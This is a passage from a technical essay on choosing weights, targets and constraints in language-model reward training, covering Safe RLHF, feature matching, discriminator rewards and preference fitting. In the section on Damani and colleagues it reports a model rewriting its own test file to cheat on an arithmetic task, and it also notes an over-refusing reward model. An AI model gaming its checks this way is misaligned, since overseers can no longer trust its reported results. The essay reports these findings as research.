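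The constraint does not explain all of the improvement, because each round used fresh comparisons and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Comparing the constraint with fixed weights is a better test. Dai and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward with seven different weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the answers of the model trained with the constraint.

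In theory, some fixed weight should do equally well, because if λ settles at a final value, a fixed weight of that size has the same best policy under the KL penalty. The seven fixed weights may have missed that value, or adjusting the weight during training may make learning easier. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The adaptive method did save the developers from searching for a weight.

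### What the limit means

The limit in *Safe RLHF* is harder to interpret than a target of 50% women because it applies to an average score, not to the share of harmful answers. If nine answers score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is very harmful. Dai and colleagues chose d on the cost model's own scale and only afterwards measured the final rate of harmful answers, which was 2.45%.

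Later methods enforce the limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model respects its limit, and requires the model to do so with high probability. The developer therefore has to choose a confidence level as well as a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several aims at once, each with its own minimum score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model is writing, without changing its parameters. It also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which more directly addresses the problem of a single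 very harmful answer.

These methods can make a limit more reliable. They give no reason for setting it at one value instead of another.

### Finding thresholds by experiment

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used test results to look for a reason to set a target at one value rather than another. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording resembled a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained policies on one reward at a time, a separate evaluation score rose at first, then fell as the reward kept increasing. They called the point where the score peaked a proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful stand-in for quality.

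The two rewards were related, so their best combination of values differed from their separate turning points. The researchers fitted a surface to the results of all the runs and used its peak to set a threshold for each reward.

The most successful method stays as close as possible to the base model while making both average rewards equal their thresholds. Fitted weights solve the same problem, except that here the target averages come from test results instead of human texts. The method beat reward training with fixed weights, even though each approach had ten preliminary runs to find its settings. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long, because the fixed weights suited only the original duration. A version that treated the thresholds as minimums did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent reward drifted past its proxy point.

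Moskovitz and colleagues then moved the thresholds by 10% in each direction. With lower thresholds the evaluation score rose faster but levelled off too early, and with higher ones the policy exploited the rewards. People who complain that formulas are ungrounded are asking for evidence like this, which can show that a threshold is wrong.

But this evidence depends on the quality of the evaluation. Human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers averaged several automatic measures of wording and variety, which brought back a combined score with equal weights, this time in the evaluation. The turning point can also vary between runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the procedure several times with a learned reward and kept the most conservative point, which was another choice by the developers.

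### Is a target easier to justify than a weight?

The best argument for targets is that people can understand and check them. An editor can decide whether one description in ten may omit a fact, then count omissions to see whether the generator meets that target. Few editors could say whether the penalty for an omission should be 1.79 points at β = 1. Unlike a weight, a target on a simple count also keeps its meaning when the developer changes the units or the base model.

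A target can still be arbitrary. Khalifa and colleagues wanted more biographies of women to counter the bias that language models absorb from their training texts. Equal shares are an obvious reading of that aim, but someone could also defend matching the share of women among people with Wikipedia pages, or among living scientists. Khalifa and colleagues did not explain why science should get 40% of the biographies and sports 10%. Those numbers demonstrated the method, but as a real policy they would need as much justification as any weight.

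Decision analysts would object that a target doesn't show how far the generator must move from the base model to meet it. Reducing omissions from 40% to 10% takes a KL divergence of 0.23 from the base model, and reducing them to 1% takes 0.46. A developer who asks for 1% because it sounds responsible may be giving up fluency or variety without noticing. With a weight, the developer at least has to state how much divergence a given reduction in omissions is worth. Targets can also contradict each other or be impossible for the generator to meet, whereas a weighted reward always ranks the available outputs.

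The choice should therefore depend on what the developer knows. If a law or an editorial policy sets a maximum error rate, a limit expresses it directly, while a weight would reach it only indirectly. If the developer knows how much harm each omission does compared with each repetition, and would accept any rates that keep the total harm low, a weight is better. Developers who use a target can also check the fitted weight afterwards. A very large weight suggests that the last few percentage points required large sacrifices elsewhere, and that the developers should reconsider the target.

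Unlike in either of these cases, Hoang and colleagues measured their targets in human translations, so nobody had to decide what the averages should be. A data-grounded constraint and a hand-set target lead to the same formula and the same training, but they need different justifications. With a data-grounded constraint, a developer can justify a generator that omits facts in 22% of its restaurant descriptions only by saying that the crowd workers did the same. That is a good justification if the aim is to write as people do, but it doesn't work for biographies, where matching the source texts would preserve whatever imbalance they contain. A developer who wants to improve on the data has to choose a target and justify that choice.

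### Correctness as a filter

Some targets need little defence, such as the requirement that every mathematical proof be correct. The filtered distribution that Kruszewski and colleagues used as their target for proofs in Lean is

p(y) = a(y) v(y) / Z

where v(y) is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. The formula contains no β and no weight, and among all distributions that produce only correct proofs, this one is closest to the base model.

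They proved that the best policy under a KL penalty also approaches this distribution as β shrinks to zero. For example, if the base model solves a problem half the time and a correct proof earns a reward of 1, the best policy solves it 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5 and 99.995% with β = 0.1. Correct proofs keep their relative probabilities at every positive β, but when β is exactly zero there is no penalty, so nothing in the objective preserves them.

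If a small β and the filter have nearly the same target, the loss of variety in reward training must come from the way training approaches it. Reward training with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ p), which is very sensitive to wrong proofs but tolerates the loss of correct ones. The opposite direction, KL(p ‖ π), is very sensitive to missing correct proofs and more tolerant of wrong ones. Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of measures with a setting α that runs from KL(p ‖ π) at 0 to KL(π ‖ p) at 1. They illustrated it with three possible outputs, of which the first and third are correct, so that the target gives each of those a probability of one half:

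| Policy's probabilities | Distance at α = 0 | at α = 0.5 | at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

The first policy is wrong a third of the time, yet it is the closest to the target at α = 0. At α = 0.9 it is the furthest away, further even than the policy that assigns almost no probability to one correct answer.

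The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured how often one attempt succeeded, how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, and how varied its proofs were. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas and theorems in the proofs, which is higher when the model uses them more evenly.

| Training | Solved, one attempt | Solved, 256 attempts | Variety |
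|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Filter, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Filter, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Filter, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved 11 fewer problems than the base model. On one problem, all 16 of its attempts were the same proof. The filter with α = 0.999 behaved almost identically, as the theory predicts, because near α = 1 the method amounts to maximising the share of correct proofs. With α = 0.25, the model did better than the base model both on single attempts and with 256 attempts.

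The advantage over ordinary reward training is smaller than the comparison with unpenalised GRPO suggests. GRPO with a strong KL penalty came within 1.3 points of the α = 0.25 model on single attempts and within three problems on 256 attempts. A GRPO variant that gives extra credit for unlikely correct proofs reached 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as the filter with α = 0.9. All these results come from one base model and one kind of task, in which a program can check every answer.

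The target has no adjustable numbers, but α still determines which parts of it the model misses when it cannot match the whole. The developer can at least base the choice of α on how people will use the model. A high α suits someone who will try each problem once, while a low α suits someone who can check hundreds of attempts in Lean and needs only one to work.

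## Rewards learned from demonstrations and comparisons

Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably tell whether a story is moving or a bug fix is easy to follow. People can instead show what they want by writing examples, called demonstrations, or by choosing the better of two texts. Developers can turn either kind of data into a reward.

### From behaviour back to a reward

Reinforcement learning searches for the best policy under a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a reward that an expert's behaviour maximises. Many rewards fit, always including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by the widest margin, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017)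 explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), had a motive close to that of Hoang and colleagues. In a task such as driving, they wrote, it may be difficult to state exactly how several aims should trade off. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, with weights w that nobody else knows. If the expert's expected features are μ and the learner's are m, the gap between their average rewards is

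w·μ − w·m = w·(μ − m)

This is zero for every possible w when m equals μ. A learner that matches the expert's features therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if the weights remain unknown.

Feature matching therefore protects a developer who does not know the right weights, a justification that Hoang and colleagues did not use. The protection depends on which features are matched. If readers also care about politeness and the developer matches only length and omissions, a rude generator can pass. Matching also prevents the learner from doing better than the expert. A generator that omits facts as often as the crowd workers did gets the same penalty for omissions as they would, however large that penalty is.

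Researchers who want to outperform an expert need to learn the expert's reward rather than copy the expert's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give this as one reason to learn a reward, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a reward is a compact description that can transfer to another agent.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dropped the assumption that the expert always acts optimally. In their maximum-entropy model, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and a base model is the starting point, fitting the maximum-entropy model to human texts gives the same weights as feature matching. The weights in the example with two faults, −1.79 for omissions and −0.81 for repetitions, are therefore a reward learned from demonstrations. This weakens the case for transfer, because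 weights fitted for one base model are usually wrong for another.

### Rewarding text that resembles the demonstrations

Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does not require a list of features. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a text is a demonstration and not the policy's own work. The policy earns a higher reward for texts that the discriminator takes for demonstrations, and the two networks keep training against each other. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both kinds, its best possible estimate is

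D(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

where ρ(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of the text under the demonstrations and the policy. Suppose that 10% of human descriptions omit a fact and that the discriminator can see only whether a description does so:

| Policy's omission rate | D with an omission | D without one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

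As in moment matching training, the penalty for an omission shrinks as the policy's omission rate approaches the human rate, and becomes a bonus when the policy's rate falls below it. But a discriminator that sees the whole text can respond to any difference from the demonstrations, including ones nobody thought to measure.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with a check for correctness:

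reward = correctness × D(φ(y))

Correctness is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. φ(y) is the part or description of the output that the discriminator takes as input. The reward is zero for a wrong answer, however natural it looks, and is higher for correct answers that resemble the demonstrations.

| Task | Before | After | Reward for passing the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, programs that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but much larger edits |
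| Stories, wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but less variety |
| Arithmetic with a flawed checker, true accuracy | 20% | 60% | Nearly all outputs cheat |

For bug fixing, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a human correction. The sizes of its edits closely matched those of the human corrections. The model rewarded only for passing tests rewrote programs from scratch, although it was prompted not to. Supervised training on the corrections kept the edits small but improved accuracy only a little. Training with the discriminator's score but without the check had the same result.

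In the story task, an output passed if a language model preferred it to a human story written for the same prompt. A stronger model judged the final results. Rewarding only these passes made more than half of the policy's stories ominous, compared with 10% of the human stories. The discriminator was given only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When it was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training.

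In the arithmetic task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the file that tested its answer, which it could rewrite to cheat. With the flawed check as the only reward, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, and adding a KL penalty at either of the two strengths tested made no real difference. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time and came close to the accuracy of a model trained with a check without the flaw.

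Another language model produced the demonstrations for this task, and a tenth of them involved cheating. Matching their distribution exactly would have preserved that rate, so distribution matching alone does not explain a cheating rate as low as 1%. The result also depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

### Does a product avoid choosing a weight?

Damani and colleagues note that multiplying correctness by resemblance requires no coefficient to balance the two. But the product still fixes how much of one can be traded for the other. The average reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average resemblance score of its correct outputs, so if the pass rate falls by 10% in relative terms, the reward still increases when that score rises by more than about 11%. A programmer who mainly wants working code might refuse that trade.

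The scale of the score is another choice. Damani and colleagues compared four functions to apply to D before multiplying. With the logarithm of the odds, the average score is negative whenever the policy differs from the demonstrations, so a policy could raise its reward by failing more often. Two other options have no upper limit, which makes training noisy. The fourth option, leaving D unchanged, was the only one that was both positive and bounded.

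However, the square root of D is also positive and bounded, and its average is also highest when the policy matches the demonstrations. It can still favour a different policy. Suppose that all the correct outputs of a policy get the same score:

| Policy | Pass rate | D | Pass rate × D | Pass rate × √D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the demonstrations | 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| More often correct | 80% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

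Damani and colleagues also tested a sum, correctness + D, with equal weights. It did about as well as the product on bug fixing but much worse on the arithmetic task. Under the sum, a solution that cheats earns about 1 even when the discriminator scores it near 0, while an honest attempt that fails but has a D of 0.5 earns only 0.5. Doubling the weight on D would make the two equal, and a larger weight would favour the honest attempt. The test therefore shows only that the product is better than an equally weighted sum.

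Giving zero reward to a bug fix that fails its tests makes sense, because such a fix is of little use however neat it looks. But this does not determine how strongly the reward should favour one correct fix over another.

### Fitting weights to people's choices

Comparisons can tell a developer something that demonstrations cannot: how much people mind each fault. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score u and assumes that people prefer text a to text b with probability

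e^{u(a)} / (e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)})

The odds of choosing a over b are therefore e^{u(a) − u(b)}. Suppose that readers prefer a flawless description to one with a repetition by 2 to 1, and prefer the one with a repetition to one with an omission by 4 to 1. A repetition then lowers u by ln 2, or 0.69, and an omission lowers it by 0.69 + ln 4, or 2.08, so one omission is as bad as three repetitions. The model also predicts that readers prefer the flawless description to the one with an omission by 8 to 1, which further data could refute.

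These weights have the meaning that weights in a hand-written reward should have. They do not depend on how often a base model makes each mistake, and if a developer changes the units of a feature, an exact fit adjusts that feature's weight to compensate. But all the weights shrink if readers choose less consistently, so a developer who uses a KL penalty still has to choose β.

Dymetman, who had helped to propose feature matching, later worked on a method of this kind with Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, 2023). They named 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and asked a language model to score each answer on them. They then added length as another feature and fitted the weights to comparisons. As in the original proposal, people chose the features and the data determined the weights, but the data were now judgements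 instead of texts.

To test the method, they generated 16 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest score. Another language model then compared it with an answer picked at random from the same 16. On a dataset of conversations, this model preferred the high-scoring answer 74% of the time. When the same scoring model learned an overall score directly, without named features, the figure was 59%. The fitted formula was also more stable. Two versions trained on separate data agreed closely once each had about 500 comparisons, whereas the direct scorers still disagreed.

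The weights depended on which model measured the features, though. With GPT-3.5 the largest weight was on helpfulness, and with the smaller Flan-T5 it was on accounting for the context. Some features also nearly restate the question, since a weight on "helpfulness" does not explain much about why people prefer helpful answers.

OpenAI researchers fitted weights to a written policy instead of to people's preferences. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model check answers for about 20 features, such as a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward was an existing helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these features. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of different quality, which the rules placed in order. The researchers then chose the weights that minimised the average of

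max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97% of its answers and answered 97% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85% of harmless requests.

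Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for a forbidden one, and the same weights multiplied by ten. A combined measure of safety and willingness to answer was 94.1 with fitted weights, 93.1 with the hand-set weights and 92.9 with the larger ones. The style of refusals varied far more, and was ideal in 77% of cases with fitted weights, 3% with the hand-set weights and 68% with the larger ones. Fitting helped because it accounted for the scale of the existing helpfulness score. But the rules had already fixed the order of answers in the data, so the data could not be used to test whether the rules were right.

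Newer methods also take the features from data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds them automatically. It matched the method of Go and colleagues with the same number of features and did better with more. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts written criteria from as few as 70 comparisons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write weighted criteria for each conversation. One of its rewards checks whether the weights are in the right order but does not determine their exact values.

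*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how noisy the judgements can be. 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on personal details from their earlier chats. A language model proposed features from the training comparisons, and their weights were fitted. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly.

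Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, or 74% for strong preferences. If people pick their favoured answer with the same probability each time, the 74% figure implies a probability of about 85%, so even a perfect model of their preferences would mispredict roughly one strong preference in seven.

### Many rewards fit the same data

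Skalse and colleagues proved that, under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons like these give more information about a reward than noiseless ones. If every reader always preferred the flawless description, then the one with a repetition, then the one with an omission, any weights that penalise an omission more than a repetition would fit. The odds of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 fix the ratio of the two penalties at three. This inference assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, and real errors may not.

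Demonstrations leave more open. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy, and Skalse and colleagues showed that this is often so while the learner stays in the same environment. It can fail when the environment changes. Suppose that a chatbot asks users a question, and half of them answer while half leave. Its behaviour can reveal the average value of asking, but not how that value divides between the two outcomes:

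| Reward if the user answers | Reward if the user leaves | Average, 50% answer | Average, 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

All three rewards explain the original behaviour equally well, but they assign different values to asking once most users answer. Skalse and colleagues proved that for rewards of this form, the original data may provide almost no information about the reward wherever the new environment behaves differently.

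Armstrong and Mindermann raised a deeper problem. People's behaviour depends on what they want and on the mistakes they make in pursuing it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour if the observer may assume a suitable pattern of mistakes. For example, the crowd workers may have wanted complete descriptions and overlooked some facts, or they may have deliberately left out facts they thought unimportant, as their instructions allowed.

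Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation of people's behavior does not help identify what they want, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that people want nothing and just happen to act as they do. Another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. And for any sensible account of what people want and how they pursue it, there is an equally simple account in which they want the opposite and consistently choose what is worst for them.

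In practice, people often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions that cannot be learned from observation alone. A developer can build in such assumptions, for instance by treating omissions of safety information as errors and omissions of trivia as choices. This is a sensible way to learn from the restaurant data, but it requires the developer to make a value judgement that the data did not contain.

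### A voting rule hidden in the data

Comparisons usually come from many people, and developers pool them to fit one score per text. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank texts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A text's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another text. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of texts compared equally often.

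Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Users would gain 1.2 units on average from seeing it, but the fitted reward favours leaving it out because comparisons record which answer people prefer, not how much it matters to them.

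The Borda count also depends on which texts the developer includes. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer a long description of a restaurant to a short one, and 40% prefer the short one. With only these two texts, the long one wins. Now add a misspelt copy of the short description. Everyone likes it less than the correct copy, but readers who prefer short texts still like it better than the long one:

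| Description | Preferred to long | Preferred to short | Preferred to misspelt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Misspelt short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short description now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about how it compares with the long one. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer the misspelt copy to the correct one, the short description's average would fall to 40% and the long one would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who supply comparisons can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

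Mu and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter a lot. Their first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added more refusals with low ratings and trained it again.

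Pooling can also hide a weight between two aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They trained scoring models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave:

| Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
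|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The half-and-half split between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons set the relative weight of the two goals, though nobody had written that weight down. A developer who collected more harmlessness comparisons would shift the balance, perhaps without meaning to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which text has the highest average benefit, because comparisons do not record how strongly each person feels. Their method estimates a range of scores for each text, which is wide when people or criteria disagree. Judging each text by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. They set the low end at the bottom 1% of the range, and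 a developer who picked another percentage would be choosing a different compromise between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

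## What stays arbitrary when the data decide

According to Hoang and colleagues, the "only arbitrariness" in feature matching is the choice of features. But the developer also chooses a dataset, a base model, a measure of distance and a way of turning a sample of texts into targets. More data can correct some of these choices but not others.

### Too few features, or too many

A generator can match a few features of the data, such as length and repetitions, and still write nonsense, so Hoang and colleagues kept likelihood training. The data still determine what the generator writes, but mostly through that training rather than through the chosen features.

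Hoang and colleagues contrasted their method with one that Ravuri and colleagues proposed the same year. Ravuri's method learns a large number of features along with the model, because only a large number can approximate a whole distribution. Jelassi and colleagues later hoped their thousands of activations would give a similar approximation.

Features this rich would rule out nonsense, but they no longer show which qualities the developer wants. When the features determine the whole distribution, feature matching and likelihood training have the same ideal solution, an exact copy of the data's distribution. Feature matching may still be a better way to reach it.

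Data can help choose features. If adding a feature makes unseen human texts more probable under the fitted model, the base model was getting that feature wrong. This test finds differences between the base model's texts and human texts, whether or not readers care about them.

### Faults in the dataset

If 10% of the references omit a fact, a generator that matches them perfectly omits one in 10% of its texts. In the restaurant data, Dušek and colleagues found that missing, added and wrong facts in the training descriptions came to 17.7% of the facts in the lists, a slightly higher rate than in the output of the plain generator they trained on those descriptions. Other datasets have similar faults. Dušek and colleagues mention a collection of paraphrases in which only 61% of the texts contained exactly the intended facts.

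One reply is to correct the data, as Dušek and colleagues did with a script that changed the fact lists. They also tried correcting only one kind of error:

| Errors corrected in the training data | Facts missed by the plain generator |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Added facts only | 13.1% |
| Missing facts only | 2.3% |
| All | 0.6% |

Correcting the data worked, but it involved a judgement about what counts as an error. One worker described Cotto as a cheap one-star coffee shop near the Portland Arms, without mentioning that it is by the river. The script removed the location from the list, so the example taught the generator to state every fact it receives. Someone who thought the worker had sensibly dropped a minor detail would have kept the location in the list, as an example of what to leave out. The script also made mistakes, and 19.5% of the 200 corrected examples that the researchers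 checked still contained at least one error.

Another response is to forbid the fault. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) aimed for the distribution closest to the base model among those whose outputs always follow a given rule. The filter for correct proofs has the same kind of target. Fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee that every output follows the rule, because it never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero.

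Blocking a forbidden word whenever it is about to appear guarantees that no text contains it, but distorts the rest of the distribution. Suppose that half of a model's descriptions begin with "Cheap" and 90% of those contain a forbidden word, while the other half never do. If we discard every text that contains the word, about 9% of the remaining texts begin with "Cheap", compared with 50% if we block the word as it comes up.

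Kim and colleagues also proved that, for some rules, no efficient generator that writes one token at a time can match the target exactly. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Their method first trains a generator to approximate the target, then has it write texts until one obeys the rule. A generator that omits a fact 40% of the time needs 1.67 attempts on average to write a complete description, and one that omits it 10% of the time needs 1.11. The closer the trained generator is to the target, the fewer attempts it needs and the less the accepted texts can differ from the target.

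The guarantee is only as reliable as the program that checks the rule. Dušek and colleagues' script made only two errors on 400 generated descriptions, so it would be a good checker for omissions, but few other qualities of a text are as easy to check. A hard constraint also overrides the data, so it can correct a fault in the dataset, but only because a person has decided that the generator should not copy that fault.

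### The base model and the measure of distance

The average rates of omissions and repetitions do not determine how often the two faults occur together. In the earlier example, people made each fault in 10% of their descriptions. Feature matching selected the distribution p that matched those rates and was closest to the base model a, as measured by KL(p ‖ a).

A developer could instead minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(a ‖ p). Or they could start from another base model with the same overall rates, 40% for omissions and 20% for repetitions, but with both faults in 15% of its descriptions instead of 8%. The results differ:

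| Kind of description | Original choices | Opposite direction of KL | Other base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 81.0% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Omission only | 9.0% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Repetition only | 9.0% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Both faults | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

All three distributions have exactly 10% omissions and 10% repetitions, so the targets give no reason to prefer one of them.

One of several arguments for the usual direction of the KL divergence comes from *Entropic Inference* (Caticha, 2012), which requires a method to keep independent things independent without information to the contrary. The two faults are independent in the original base model. They remain independent in the first column, where their joint rate of 1% is 10% of 10%. In the second column they occur together more often than chance would predict, although nothing in the base model or the targets implied this.

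*Information and Entropy* (2007) argues from large samples. Suppose we draw many texts from the base model and, by luck, 10% contain an omission and 10% a repetition. The most probable make-up of such a sample is the one that minimises KL(p ‖ a). With 1,000 texts, the make-up in the first column is more than ten times as probable as the one in the second. *Information and Entropy* concludes that a family of rival measures conflicts with the laws of large numbers and "must be discarded". However, people's descriptions do not come from the base model, so the argument applies to feature matching only by analogy.

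In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997), the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink reviewed arguments that maximum entropy is the only consistent method. He concluded that the proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that a wider class of methods, based on measures called Rényi entropies, also meets the reasonable requirements.

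A newer argument for the KL divergence depends on what a developer can calculate. Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026), in *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, accept that there is no reason in advance to prefer it. They consider f-divergences, a large class of measures based on the ratio between two probabilities. Each measure leads to its own family of fitted distributions, just as the KL divergence leads to the exponential formula. A developer would like the member of that family closest to the true distribution of human texts, but finding it directly would require knowing the true distribution. The developer has only the averages, which are enough to find the member whose averages match.

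With the KL divergence, matching the averages also gives the best approximation in the family. Bec and colleagues proved that KL is the only smooth f-divergence for which this holds whatever the features. With any other, a developer could match the averages and still miss a better approximation in the same family. This is a good reason to use the KL divergence when only averages are available, although the theorem uses each divergence to measure closeness in its own case, rather than one common measure for all.

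No similar theorem determines which base model to use, but a developer can test the choice against data. The human descriptions show how often both faults occur together, and adding this as a third feature would make all three columns agree. The base model would still determine everything the features do not measure, such as word choice. The developer could compare base models by how well their fitted versions predict unseen human texts.

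The measure of distance matters again when a generator is trained towards the target, as in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments on proofs. They noted that the measure could affect the result by changing the path that training takes or by changing which imperfect policy counts as best. They suggested separating these effects by starting with a measure that favours variety and gradually moving to one that favours precision, but left the experiment for later.

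### Are averages the right constraints?

Feature matching requires the model's expected features to equal certain numbers, but a developer has only a sample of texts. The usual rule sets each expected feature equal to its average in the sample. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) pointed out that other rules can lead to very different probabilities and that Jaynes's argument for the usual rule is unsatisfactory.

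The same sample can give different targets, depending on the rule used to set them. Of the 50 restaurant descriptions that Novikova and colleagues checked, 11 omitted a fact, so the usual rule sets the target rate at 22%. A more cautious rule could require only that the rate lie within the sample's margin of error, roughly 11% to 33%. If the base model omits facts 40% of the time, the closest distribution that meets this condition has a rate of 33%. If the base model's rate is 30%, the cautious rule changes nothing. The usual rule would lower the rate to 22% in both cases.

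With very few observations, the usual maximum-entropy rule can give absurd results. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, considers two rolls of a die that average 5. The rule gives the next roll a 48% chance of being a six, although two high rolls are hardly evidence of a loaded die. It also gives a one a 2% chance, but neither of the two rolls already made could have been a one, because the other would have to be a nine.

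Jaynes knew that measured averages are uncertain. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) lists three responses he considered: treating the averages as exact, building their uncertainty into the method, and adding constraints on the variance. It argues that the laws of probability require the second, which Jaynes had dismissed as ad hoc, and rejects the other two as untenable.

One defence of the usual rule is that the problem disappears in large samples. Caticha warns that a sample average is not an expected value, but shows how the two converge. Suppose that the model has the exponential form and that the developer starts with a prior, a distribution that says which values of the weight λ are plausible before seeing the data. The most probable λ then satisfies

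expected feature = sample average + (1/n) × slope of the log prior at λ

where n is the number of texts. Suppose that the base model omits facts 40% of the time, the human texts do so 10% of the time, and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 50 texts, the fitted omission rate is 13.0%. With 5,000, it is 10.04%, and the cautious rule based on the margin of error gives 10.8%. The choice of rule has then almost stopped mattering.

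This defence depends on having many texts for each quantity the developer estimates. Hoang and colleagues usually had one reference for each sentence, and relied on errors cancelling out across similar sentences. Porta Mana adds that the approximation makes sense only if observations far outnumber possible outcomes, but there are always more possible texts than texts in any dataset. A developer with two yes-or-no features can reply that only four kinds of description need counting, and that 5,000 texts are plenty for that. This reply is no longer convincing when there are thousands of features.

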